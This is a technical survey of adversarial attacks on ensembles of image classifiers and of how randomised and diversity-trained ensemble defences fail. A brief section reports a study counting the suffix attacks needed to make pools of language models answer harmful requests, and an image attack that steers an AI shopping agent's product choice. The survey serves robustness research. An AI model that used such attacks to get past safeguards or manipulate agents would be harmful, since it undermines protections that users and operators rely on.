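The approximate attack's result on the linear models is a reason for caution about the ImageNet figure. It left a maximum accuracy of 52%, only slightly below the averaged ensemble's 55% and far above the exact attack's 16.8%. The approximate attack used the bounded loss instead of counting errors, both to find best responses and to update the models' weights, and either change could have weakened it.

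The PGD search for best responses failed on some images where one perturbation could fool all five models. Exact best responses fooled all five on 70 of the 100 images. If PGD had also succeeded on those 70, the maximum accuracy would have been at most 30%. PGD's convergence guarantee applies only to models with two labels, and these had three. For the ImageNet networks there is no exact result, so nobody knows how far below 24.2% the best possible attack would push accuracy.

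### Shifting weight during one attack

Multiplicative weights runs PGD again in every round. The min-max attack from Wang and colleagues (2019) instead changes the models' weights during a single run. Let $F_i(\delta)$ be a loss that falls as the perturbation gets closer to fooling model $i$. With $K$ models, the attack seeks

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2,$$

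where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The first term puts weight on the models that are hardest to fool, and the second penalises unequal weights.

When the constant $\gamma$ is 0, the attack optimizes only for the worst case, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches a plain average. For example, if two models have losses of 3 and 1, the best weights are 1 and 0 for $\gamma = 2$, 0.75 and 0.25 for $\gamma = 4$, and 0.55 and 0.45 for $\gamma = 20$. Without the penalty, all the weight can jump from one model to another between steps, which makes the search unstable. Wang and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 7 when attacking sets of models.

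The attack starts with an initial perturbation and initial weights, and alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the weights fixed and take one gradient step that lowers the weighted loss. Project the perturbation back into the budget.
2. Hold the perturbation fixed and replace $w$ with $w + \beta\,[F(\delta) - \gamma(w - 1/K)]$, where $\beta$ is a step size. Then subtract the same number from every weight and set negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights sum to 1.

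Each round needs one gradient per model, the same as PGD on an equally weighted loss. The attack produces a single perturbation, so it cannot reproduce the benefit of randomising. If the loss is the correct label's lead, the attack's objective fails for every value of $\gamma$ on the two-classifier example with a budget of 1, as the reverse hinge relaxation does.

Wang and colleagues prove that the attack converges at a rate proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. The theorem requires a convex, closed and bounded set of perturbations, and losses whose gradients change at a rate of at most $L$. The step size for the perturbation must be at most $1/L$, and $\beta$ must be below $1/\gamma$. The theorem guarantees convergence only to a *stationary point*, where the gradients give no direction for further improvement, and which may be far from the best attack.

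The experiments also do not meet these conditions. The networks contain ReLU units and max-pooling layers, whose gradients can change abruptly. One of the budgets limits the number of changed pixels, so the set of allowed perturbations is not convex.

#### Results on digits and small photographs

The gain was clearest on four networks trained on MNIST digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. Model A is fully connected, and B, C and D are convolutional.

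| Attack | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C | Accuracy of D | All-model success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

The min-max attack succeeded slightly less often on A and B but much more often on C and D. On this set, it also lowered mean accuracy from 19% to 4%.

Wang and colleagues summarise their gains as 40.79% on MNIST and 17.48% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. These are relative increases, not percentage points, so the 42-point rise from 48.17% to 90.16% counts as an 87% gain. Averaged over the same experiments, all-model success rose by about 24 percentage points on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

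On CIFAR-10, most of the min-max attack's improvement over equal weights comes from one unusual model. One set combined VGG-16, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet with a fully connected network that labelled only 55% of clean images correctly. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, the attack with equal weights reduced the three stronger networks to below 3% accuracy but left the fully connected network at 25.8%. The min-max attack cut that network's accuracy to 13.5% and raised all-model success from 70.5% to 81.2%, although the other three networks became slightly more accurate.

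The loss may also have put the equal-weights attack at a disadvantage. The attack can keep improving its loss on a model it has already fooled until the wrong label leads by 50, so easily fooled models continue to influence the gradient long after they are fooled. Perdomo and Singer's reverse hinge loss removes that influence without changing any weights. Neither paper compares its attack with the other's, so it is unclear how much adaptive weights would help an attack that already uses a better loss.

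#### What the weights reveal

Wang and colleagues use the learned weights to identify the models that are hardest to fool. On MNIST, the weight on model D rose to 0.45 early in the attack and fell to 0.3 as the attack began to succeed. The final weights, from highest to lowest, were those on C, D, A and B, the same order as the models' accuracies under equal weights.

They also state that a more robust model always receives a larger weight, but their measurements contradict this. A single gradient-sign step against each model separately, with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, left A with 18.9% accuracy and B with 51.0%, yet A received more weight than B in the joint attack. The weights also depend on the scale of each model's scores, which does not affect its decisions. A high weight therefore identifies a model that limits the success of this particular attack, which may not be the most robust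 model in general.

An attacker can use the same objective to find one perturbation that works on many images, or one that still works after transformations such as cropping and rotation. Each loss in the objective then corresponds to an image or a transformation instead of a model.

#### Weighting by success instead of loss

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, base the weights more directly on which models the attack has already fooled. At each step they choose weights that minimise

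$$\Big\|\sum_i w_i g_i\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda\left[\sum_{i\ \text{fooled}} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{u}\Big(1 - \sum_{i\ \text{not fooled}} w_i\Big)^2\right],$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of model $i$'s loss, $u$ is the number of models not yet fooled, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

The first term comes from a standard method for optimising several objectives at once. It finds a direction that increases every model's loss where one exists, but it gives more weight to models with short gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is ten times as long, the model with the shorter gradient gets 99% of the weight, even if the attack has already fooled it. The second term corrects this by moving weight to models that still classify the input correctly.

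Bui and colleagues found that ordinary networks were too easy to fool for a useful comparison, so they attacked adversarially trained ones. They report that their attack beat the other methods they tested by a wide margin.

### Controlling each model's answer

An attacker may want to fool some models but not others. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST networks that differed only in their random initial weights. They specified the answer they wanted from each network and used gradient steps to reduce the total distance between those answers and the networks' outputs.

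In one experiment with four networks, the attacker tried to make chosen networks read a 0 as a 9 while the rest still read it as a 0. The attack succeeded on all 25 test images for each of the 15 possible choices of networks to fool. A version of the gradient-sign method also succeeded when each attacked network had its own randomly chosen wrong label. Even networks with the same design and training data therefore had decision boundaries different enough for an attacker to fool some and not others.

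Khan and colleagues were surprised that perturbations tended to get smaller as more networks were attacked. They suggest that their search was not finding the smallest perturbations. That may be true, but the same result could occur even if the search did find them, because attacking one network meant keeping the other three correct, and attacking all four removed that requirement. Fooling more networks is only guaranteed to need at least as large a perturbation if all the earlier requirements stay in place.

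Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, extended this to six pretrained ImageNet networks, three designed for mobile devices and three versions of DenseNet. The six networks classified one perturbed photograph of a Gila monster, a lizard, as "bison", "balloon", "pole", "acorn", "washbasin" and "custard apple".

Their method extends DeepFool to several models. At each step it approximates every network as linear and calculates how far the input must move for that network to output its chosen target label. One version then moves towards the target that is furthest away, another follows a weighted average of all the directions, and a third tries to reach every target boundary at once. A limit on the step size reduces the error when the linear approximation is poor.

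They tested four patterns of wrong answers:

- the same wrong label from every network, with the attack free to choose among the ten likeliest;
- a random label for each network;
- the label that the networks together ranked as least likely;
- very unlikely labels, chosen so that the networks' gradients conflicted as much as possible.

Every attempt succeeded, on 52 to 74 images per set. The first pattern took an average of 25 to 58 steps on all six networks, and the harder patterns took far more steps. Sets of networks with different designs needed larger perturbations than sets of DenseNets, although Megyeri and colleagues had expected the opposite.

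These success rates can't be compared with Perdomo and Singer's, because the attack could enlarge the perturbation until it worked. Megyeri and colleagues report average changes below 1% of the range of a colour value. On a 224-by-224 image, 1% corresponds to an $\ell_2$ length of about 3.9, nearly five times Perdomo and Singer's budget. Both selective studies are small and predate current models, and neither tests adversarially trained networks.

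### Joint attacks on current models

More recent work covers language models and models that process both text and images. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) ask how many different attacks are needed to break a chosen share of a known pool of models. A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. Their measure, *systemic adversarial robustness*, is the number of attacks divided by the number of models.

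They estimate it with a greedy search that attacks all the models together, removes those it breaks, and repeats this on the rest until it has broken enough of the pool. The result is an upper bound, because each joint attack may miss a better one and the greedy choices may not give the smallest collection.

This number is related to the value of the attacker's game but differs from it. If $k$ perturbations together fool every model, drawing one at random limits each model's accuracy to at most $1 - 1/k$, but the attacker can sometimes do much better. In the earlier example of nine models, where each perturbation fools all but one, any two perturbations together fool every model, so the number is 2 and the guaranteed limit is 50%. Drawing at random from all nine perturbations reduces each model's accuracy to 11%. The number is the relevant measure when the attacker can try several inputs,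 and the value of the game is relevant when the attacker gets a single attempt.

For language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues counted a harmful answer to a harmful request as a failure. Their main attack added text to the end of the request. They studied *distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. They used first DeepSeek-R1 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher. The table gives the average number of attacks their search needed to break every model.

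| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

They conclude that a shared teacher gives models shared weaknesses. However, comparing the same models before and after distillation does not separate the effect of sharing a teacher from that of the additional training. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, and a model that answers the original harmful request counts as broken without any attack. In another pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the systemic measure fell by 15.0%, so weaker individual models may not explain the whole effect.

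Attacking several models with one image can also lower the attack's success on each. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack that influences which product an AI agent selects in an online shop. Optimising one image for Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together lowered the attack's success by roughly 5 to 7 points on Qwen3-VL and more than 20 on Kimi-VL, compared with images made for one model. Min-max weighting was designed to reduce uneven drops like these.

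Equal weighting is still used. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which perturbs images in exercises to hinder cheating with AI, minimises the plain average loss over six open-weight multimodal models. It uses the six as surrogates for other models, so the worst case within the set is not the main concern.

### Models outside the set

None of these attacks is guaranteed to work on a model that the attacker left out. *Maximum accuracy* and *all-model success* describe only the listed models, and adding one more can change both completely. In *What's in the box?!* (2021), an attack computed on all four models in a set reduced every model's accuracy to nearly zero, but a model omitted from the computation stayed much more accurate.

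Khan and colleagues also measured the effect on a network that their attack had not used. When they deliberately fooled one network but not another, a third network's average confidence in the right label was 0.78, compared with 0.84 after an ordinary attack on one network. A fifth network's confidence fell further as they attacked more of the other four, but these averages come from only 25 images and nearly identical networks.

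The attack that works best on a known set may not transfer best to unseen models. Perdomo and Singer point out that attacks on averaged ensembles worked well against unseen models in earlier work but did poorly against their known sets. They did not test their own perturbations on any network outside the five.

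## Experiments on randomised ensembles

A randomised ensemble runs only one of its models on each input, so it needs no more computation per answer than a single model, whereas a combined ensemble has to run every member. In theory, randomising also limits attacks when no single perturbation fools every member, because an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the model is drawn succeeds only part of the time. Researchers have tested whether trained neural networks differ enough for this to matter, and their conclusions have changed as they have built better attacks.

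### The case for a random draw

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues study a game in which the attacker is penalised for altering inputs. In the simplest version, the penalty is $c$, between 0 and 1, for every input altered. Let $h_1$ be any single classifier, and let $h_2$ be the classifier that does best on the inputs altered by the attacker's best attack on $h_1$. Pinot and colleagues prove that drawing $h_1$ with probability $a$ and $h_2$ otherwise beats $h_1$ alone, as long as $a$ exceeds both $c$ and $1-c$.

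This theorem depends on the penalty $c$ for attacking. Fooling only $h_2$ gains the attacker $1-a$, which is less than $c$, so the attack isn't worthwhile. Fooling only $h_1$ now gains $a$ instead of 1. The defender therefore weakens the old attacks without making new ones worthwhile. In the usual robustness test, however, attacks within the budget carry no penalty. With $c = 0$, the condition would require a probability above 1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

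Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, *boosted adversarial training*:

1. Train the first model by adversarial training.
2. Use PGD to make a copy of the training data that fools the first model.
3. Train the second model on this copy in the ordinary way.
4. Try several probabilities for the draw and keep the best. Their reported results use 0.8 for the first model and 0.2 for the second.

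They tested the mixture with 100 steps of expected-loss PGD. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, the mixture kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 40%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 to 3 points. When Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the training with ResNet-20, a small image network, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose more, from 45.66% to 61.10%.

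### What expected-loss PGD really attacks

Dbouk and Shanbhag traced most of this gain to the attack used in the test. For linear classifiers with two labels, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$g = -y \sum_i p_i s_i w_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of drawing model $i$, $w_i$ is its weight vector, and $s_i$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. Ordinary PGD would take exactly the same step against a single linear classifier with the weight vector $\sum_i p_i s_i w_i$. This averaged classifier changes from step to step and may not resemble any member of the ensemble. In the two-classifier example with a budget of 1, attacking it leads to (0.707, 0.707), which fools neither real classifier.

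Their formal proof that the method is *inconsistent*, meaning that it can miss an attack that exists, uses two classifiers with opposite weights. In one dimension, let the scores be $1+v$ and $1-v$, the correct label +1, and the budget 2. Moving to −2 fools the first classifier, and moving to 2 fools the second. If PGD starts at $v = 0$, the two gradients cancel and it never moves, but it finds an attack from any other starting point. The failure in the other two-classifier example is more serious, because restarting from a different point does not help.

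Restarts did not help on real networks either. Against the ResNet-20 mixture, expected-loss PGD left 61.10% accuracy without a random start, 62.80% with one, and 62.95% with ten restarts. The attack keeps the perturbation with the highest expected loss across restarts, but that perturbation may fool fewer models than one with a lower expected loss.

The results for the individual models already rule out 61.10%. Under PGD, the first model kept 45.66% accuracy and the second kept none. The defender drew the first with a probability of about 0.9. On the 54.34% of images where PGD fools the first model, an attacker can use that perturbation and leave an expected accuracy of at most 0.1. On the rest, the attacker can fool the second model and leave at most 0.9. The mixture's accuracy is therefore no higher than

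$$0.5434 \times 0.1 + 0.4566 \times 0.9 \approx 46.5\%.$$

Dbouk and Shanbhag report that when the first model was selected with probability 0.8 or more, attacking it alone worked much better than any version of expected-loss PGD. Attacking the two models separately and keeping the better result for each image would have revealed this. The second model had learned to recognise images made to fool the first, but had no defence against perturbations aimed at itself.

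### ARC: one model at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement is called ARC, short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". For linear classifiers with two labels it works as follows.

1. Sort the models by probability, highest first, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next model, find the distance $\zeta$ from the original input to its decision boundary and the most direct way across.
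3. Add a step in that direction to the current perturbation $\delta$, then rescale the total to the full budget $\varepsilon$.
4. Keep the new perturbation if it lowers the mixture's expected accuracy. Otherwise, return to the previous one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each model has had one turn.

The size of the step in part 3 is

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - \zeta}\left|\frac{y\, w_i \cdot \delta}{\|w_i\|_q} + \zeta\right| + \rho,$$

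where $\|w_i\|_q$ is the length of the weight vector in the norm that matches the budget ($q = 2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget), and $\rho$ is a small constant, set to $0.05\varepsilon$. This is large enough to fool model $i$ after rescaling whenever $\zeta$ is below the budget, whatever the earlier perturbation was. ARC therefore always fools at least one model if any can be fooled and all were right to begin with.

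For neural networks, ARC treats each model as linear around the current point, as DeepFool does. It takes limited steps and goes through all the models again in every round. Finding the nearest boundary is slow when there are many labels, but checking only four rival labels made ARC about 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without loss of accuracy.

The table gives robust accuracy for mixtures made by boosted adversarial training, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). The single model is the first member of the mixture. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

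| Data | Single model, PGD | Single model, ARC | Mixture, expected-loss PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Dbouk and Shanbhag compare the CIFAR-10 mixture's 40.71% with the single model's 45.66% and conclude that mixing made the result about 5 points worse, but the two figures come from different attacks. When ARC is used on both, the mixture is less than 2 points worse than the single model. The gain from mixing still disappears, but the harm is smaller than they conclude.

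Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same flaw in a mixture trained without boosting. It drew at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes ensemble members vulnerable to different perturbations. Each network was about 87% accurate on images made to fool the others. The mixture was 43.36% accurate under expected-loss PGD, about the same as one adversarially trained model, but only 14.88% accurate under ARC.

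### A ceiling on the gain from two models

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out how much mixing could achieve in principle. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two classifiers' error rates under the best attack, and let $r$ be the share of inputs in a matching penny configuration, where the attacker can fool either one but not both together. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* shows that an even split has an error rate of

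$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2 - r),$$

and that no mixture of the two can have an error rate below

$$\min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}\max(e_1, e_2),\ \min(e_1, e_2)\right\}.$$

Boosted adversarial training produces an unfavourable pair because its second model has no robustness. With $e_2 = 1$, the mixture can't exceed 50% accuracy unless the first model does so alone. On SVHN the first model kept only 49.01% under ARC, so the mixture's 52.01% is also too high, and ARC must have missed some attacks on the mixture. The apparent 3-point gain is therefore not evidence that mixing helped.

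On CIFAR-10, the first model's error rate under ARC was 57.6%. Choosing between the two models with equal probability would do better only if $r$ exceeded 42.4%, which means that nearly three quarters of the inputs on which the first model can be fooled would need to have no single perturbation that fools both models. Unequal probabilities, like those that looked best under expected-loss PGD, can never be the unique best choice for two models. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability on CIFAR-10 and measured robustness with ARC, the first model alone did best.

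Randomising evenly between two equally robust models works better, because it lowers the error rate by $r/2$. Suppose each model errs on 55% of inputs under attack. If no perturbation fools both, the error rate falls to 27.5%. If a shared perturbation exists for four fifths of the inputs on which each can be fooled, $r$ is 11% and the error rate falls to 49.5%. The same perturbation often fools separately trained networks, so the second case is more realistic.

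In their 2022 experiments, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately by adversarial training, each with about 62% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack. Drawing at random from all eight improved this accuracy by less than 3 percentage points over a single network. ARC and expected-loss PGD gave similar results on these mixtures, presumably because every member was robust, so no weak one distorted the average.

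### The lattice climber attack

ARC fixes one weakness but introduces another, since it can miss a perturbation that fools both classifiers. In the two-classifier example with a budget of 1.2, it starts with (1.2, 0), which fools the first classifier. The step for the second classifier then gives about (0.53, 1.08), which fools only the second. ARC stops at 50% accuracy, although expected-loss PGD finds (0.849, 0.849), which fools both.

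Gnecco Heredia and colleagues designed the *lattice climber attack* to handle both situations. They start from a classifier's *vulnerability region*, the set of perturbed inputs within the budget that fool it. The region of a group is the overlap of its members' regions. For two classifiers, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, list four possible arrangements:

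| Arrangement | Best target | Highest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither classifier has a vulnerability region | None | 0 |
| Only one has a region | That classifier | Its probability |
| Both have regions, with no overlap | The more probable classifier | The larger probability |
| The regions overlap | Both | 1 |

With more classifiers, the groups that one perturbation can fool together form a *lattice* (strictly, a lower semilattice). The empty group is at the bottom, and each group lies below the larger foolable groups that contain it. Moving up to a larger group always helps the attacker, because it adds another model's probability to the error. A group is *maximal* if the attacker cannot add another model to it.

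Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this structure to grade attacks. An *effective* attack, which Dbouk and Shanbhag called consistent, raises the mixture's error whenever possible. A *maximal* attack always ends at a maximal group. An *optimal* attack finds the group with the highest total probability. Finding that group is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. ARC is effective for binary linear classifiers but not maximal, and expected-loss PGD is neither.

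The lattice climber builds up a pool of models that it can fool together:

1. Sort the models, usually by decreasing probability. Start with an empty pool and no perturbation.
2. Add the next model to the pool.
3. Starting from the current perturbation, run PGD to minimise the average reverse hinge loss over the pool.
4. If the result fools every model in the pool, keep both the new perturbation and the new model. Otherwise, remove that model and return to the previous perturbation.
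5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every model has had a turn.

With one model in the pool, this attack resembles ARC. As the pool grows, it becomes more like an attack on the average, but it leaves out the models that would pull the perturbation in a useless direction. On the two-classifier example, it gets the best possible result at both budgets.

| Attack | Expected accuracy left, budget 1 | Expected accuracy left, budget 1.2 |
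|---|---|---|
| Expected-loss PGD | 100% | 0% |
| ARC | 50% | 50% |
| Lattice climber | 50% | 0% |

A maximal group doesn't always give the highest error. Suppose the defender draws model A with probability 0.4 and models B, C and D with probability 0.2 each. One perturbation can fool B, C and D together, but no perturbation can fool A and any of the others. If the lattice climber starts with A, the most probable model, it can't add another model and stops at an error of 40%, whereas if it starts with B, C or D, it reaches 60%. Trying several orders can therefore improve the attack.

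Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the attack is maximal for linear classifiers with two labels. Their proof contains a mistake about the values of the reverse hinge loss, which must be corrected by adding a safety margin.

No such guarantee exists for neural networks, so the version for networks keeps any new perturbation that raises the mixture's error, even if it no longer fools every model in the pool. It then resets the pool to the models that the current perturbation fools.

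### Comparing the three attacks

The attacks need different numbers of gradient computations for the same number of steps $T$ and models $m$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gave the two older attacks more steps, so that extra computation could not explain any advantage of their own attack.

| Attack | Gradient computations | Most steps allowed | Most computations for five models |
|---|---|---|---|
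| Expected-loss PGD | $Tm$ | 500, with 5 restarts | 12,500 |
| ARC | up to $4Tm$ | 200 | 4,000 |
| Lattice climber | up to $Tm(m+1)/2$ | 50 | 750 |

The amount of computation the lattice climber needs grows with the square of the number of models. For the same number of steps, the upper limit on its computation is higher than ARC's when there are more than seven models.

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 mixtures of three, five or eight networks. The training methods included ADP and GAL, which, like DVERGE, try to make the members differ, and MRBoost, which trains combined ensembles by boosting. BARRE, their own boosting method from 2023, is designed for random draws. These are some of the results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Networks are ResNet-20 unless marked otherwise.

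| Mixture | Expected-loss PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 5 models | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 5 | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| BARRE, 5 | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| MRBoost, 5 | 46.3% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| MRBoost, 5 (ResNet-18) | 47.1% | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| DVERGE, 5 | 35.3% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| GAL, 3 | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL, 8 | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
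| ADP, 5 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The lattice climber was the strongest attack on all nine of the more robust mixtures, which used adversarial training, DVERGE with adversarial training, BARRE or MRBoost. On average, it reduced accuracy by 4.9 points more than ARC did. Expected-loss PGD, with its extra steps and restarts, also beat ARC on eight of the nine. Compared with the stronger older attack on each mixture, the lattice climber reduced accuracy by about 3.2 points more on average, but by only 0.6 points more on the ResNet-18 mixture.

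Expected-loss PGD did better than the lattice climber on other mixtures. It was the strongest attack on all three ADP mixtures at this budget, though by only 1 to 3 points and with almost no accuracy left to remove. The gap was much larger on the eight-model GAL mixture, where expected-loss PGD left 3.9% accuracy and the lattice climber left 15.9%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that the GAL networks differ close to the original image but share weaknesses elsewhere within the budget, which a long attack on all of them can find.

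The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between defences. The eight-model GAL mixture looks weaker than the three-model one under expected-loss PGD (3.9% accuracy against 14.5%) but stronger under the lattice climber (15.9% against 0.9%). The sensible estimate for each mixture is its lowest accuracy under any attack, and keeping the best perturbation for each image could lower it further.

At a budget of 0.01, each of the three attacks was strongest on one of the ADP mixtures. Expected-loss PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of three undefended networks, leaving 15.0% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for ARC and 1.7% for the lattice climber.

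More computation would strengthen the lattice climber's results. On five networks trained with both DVERGE and adversarial training, random starts, restarts and further tuning lowered accuracy under its attack from 39.9% to 36.5%. The same changes lowered accuracy under ARC only from 44.6% to 43.6%. For four mixtures of five models, trying ten random orders of the models gave results within 0.4 points of trying all 120. This doesn't show how close the attack is to optimal, because PGD can miss a shared perturbation in any order.

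### Training a mixture against its own attacks

These attacks did not make adversarial training more useful, although stronger attacks often do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues trained mixtures on perturbations aimed at the whole mixture, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, then measured the lowest accuracy under several attacks.

| Networks | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
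|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Expected-loss PGD | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Small convolutional | Lattice climber | 64.0% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-20 | Expected-loss PGD | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20 | Lattice climber | 83.1% | 49.6% |
| ResNet-20 | ARC | 84.5% | 46.5% |
| ResNet-110 | Expected-loss PGD | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-110 | Lattice climber | 80.7% | 46.3% |

Training with ARC or the lattice climber produced higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as one would expect from a weaker training attack. The loss may partly explain this. The reverse hinge loss stops pushing an image once the model misclassifies it, so the lattice climber can leave training images just across the decision boundary, while cross-entropy keeps pushing them further. ARC focuses on one model at a time and may produce examples that are easy for the others. Neither explanation has been tested directly.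 Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same pattern and trained BARRE with expected-loss PGD instead of their own ARC.

BARRE is the best evidence that a mixture can keep some of the claimed gain. Under the lattice climber, its five ResNet-20 networks kept 46.1% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for five networks from ordinary adversarial training. The single ResNet-20 in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 tests kept 42.36% under ARC, with almost the same clean accuracy as BARRE. About 4 of the original 15 points therefore remain. This remaining gain is uncertain because the single model faced a different attack with a slightly larger budget, and repeated runs of the lattice climber with random orders lowered BARRE's accuracy by about another point. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues regard BARRE's robustness as similar to that of a single network.

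The main argument for picking one network at random from an ensemble is now that it saves computation when the system runs. MRBoost's combined ensembles are more robust than a single network of the same design but need four to five times as much computation per input. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper shows that a larger adversarially trained network can match them in both robustness and computation. It also reports that BARRE comes close to the same robustness while running only one small network at a time, although the defender still has to train and store all the networks.

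## Experiments on ensembles built as a defence

A combined ensemble is in effect one larger network, so an attacker who knows its members and the rule that combines them can run PGD on the whole ensemble. The only new difficulty is getting a useful gradient through the combining rule. Several published defences looked strong because they were first tested without useful gradients or with attacks that were stopped too early.

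### Differentiating through the combining rule

With two labels, let $m_i$ be the right label's lead in member $i$'s logits, and $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-m_i})$ the probability that this member gives the right label. For $N$ members the two common averages have the gradients

$$\nabla\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla m_i, \qquad \nabla\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i.$$

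The gradient of the averaged logits includes every member's gradient in full, even when the perturbation already fools that member. Averaging probabilities instead multiplies each member's gradient by $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 for a member that outputs a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 for one that outputs 0.999. The attack then gives little weight to members that are already wrong with high confidence, but it can also stall against members that are right with high confidence. The attacker can avoid the stall by using the gradient of the averaged logits, even if the defence averages probabilities.

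A majority vote gives no useful gradient at all. The count of votes stays constant until some member changes its answer, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore chooses the steps with a smooth stand-in, usually the average of the members' probabilities, and checks the result against the real vote. The stand-in is imperfect, because the three rules can disagree:

| Right label's probability in three members | Average probability | Average lead in logits | Majority vote |
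|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.42, wrong | −0.71, wrong | right |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.12 | 0.51, right | −0.10, wrong | right |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.60, right | 0.60, right | wrong |

An attack that stopped once the average was wrong would fail against the vote in the first row. In the last row, it would continue even though the vote was already wrong.

### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations, using full knowledge of each defence and an optimiser that looks for the smallest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation.

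*Feature squeezing* runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence. He et al. fooled it on every test image. On MNIST digits this took an average perturbation of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 for no defence. They call these changes small, but 4.76 amounts to shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.17, so the defence did force the attacker to change the images more. On CIFAR-10 photographs, fooling the full defence took 0.60, less than the 0.95 for colour reduction alone. An image that passes the combined check nearly always has to fool the classifier on the copy with fewer colours too, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller perturbations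 that would have worked.

The second combination, *specialists+1*, has one classifier for all ten digits and twenty specialists for subsets of them. Its designers expected that no perturbation could fool all the classifiers at once. An attack by He and colleagues, which added up the members' losses, made every applicable member agree on a wrong digit chosen by the attacker, and it succeeded on every image. The perturbation was 81% longer than the one needed to fool a single classifier.

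He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, rejecting an image if any detector flagged it. The perturbation needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18. They suggest that transfer between the detectors made the attack easy, but their measurements only partly support this. Perturbations made against one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. The joint attack did not need transfer, because it optimised against all three detectors at once.

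*ATHENA* (2020) revived the ensemble defence with a larger number of classifiers. It trains each one on a differently transformed copy of the data and combines them by a rule such as a majority vote. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) attacked ensembles of this kind adaptively and found that they were less robust than expected.

### Training the members to differ

Other researchers tried to build diversity into training, so that a perturbation which fools one member leaves the rest unharmed.

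- **ADP** rewards members for spreading their remaining probability over the wrong labels in different ways.
- **GAL** makes the members' loss gradients point in different directions.
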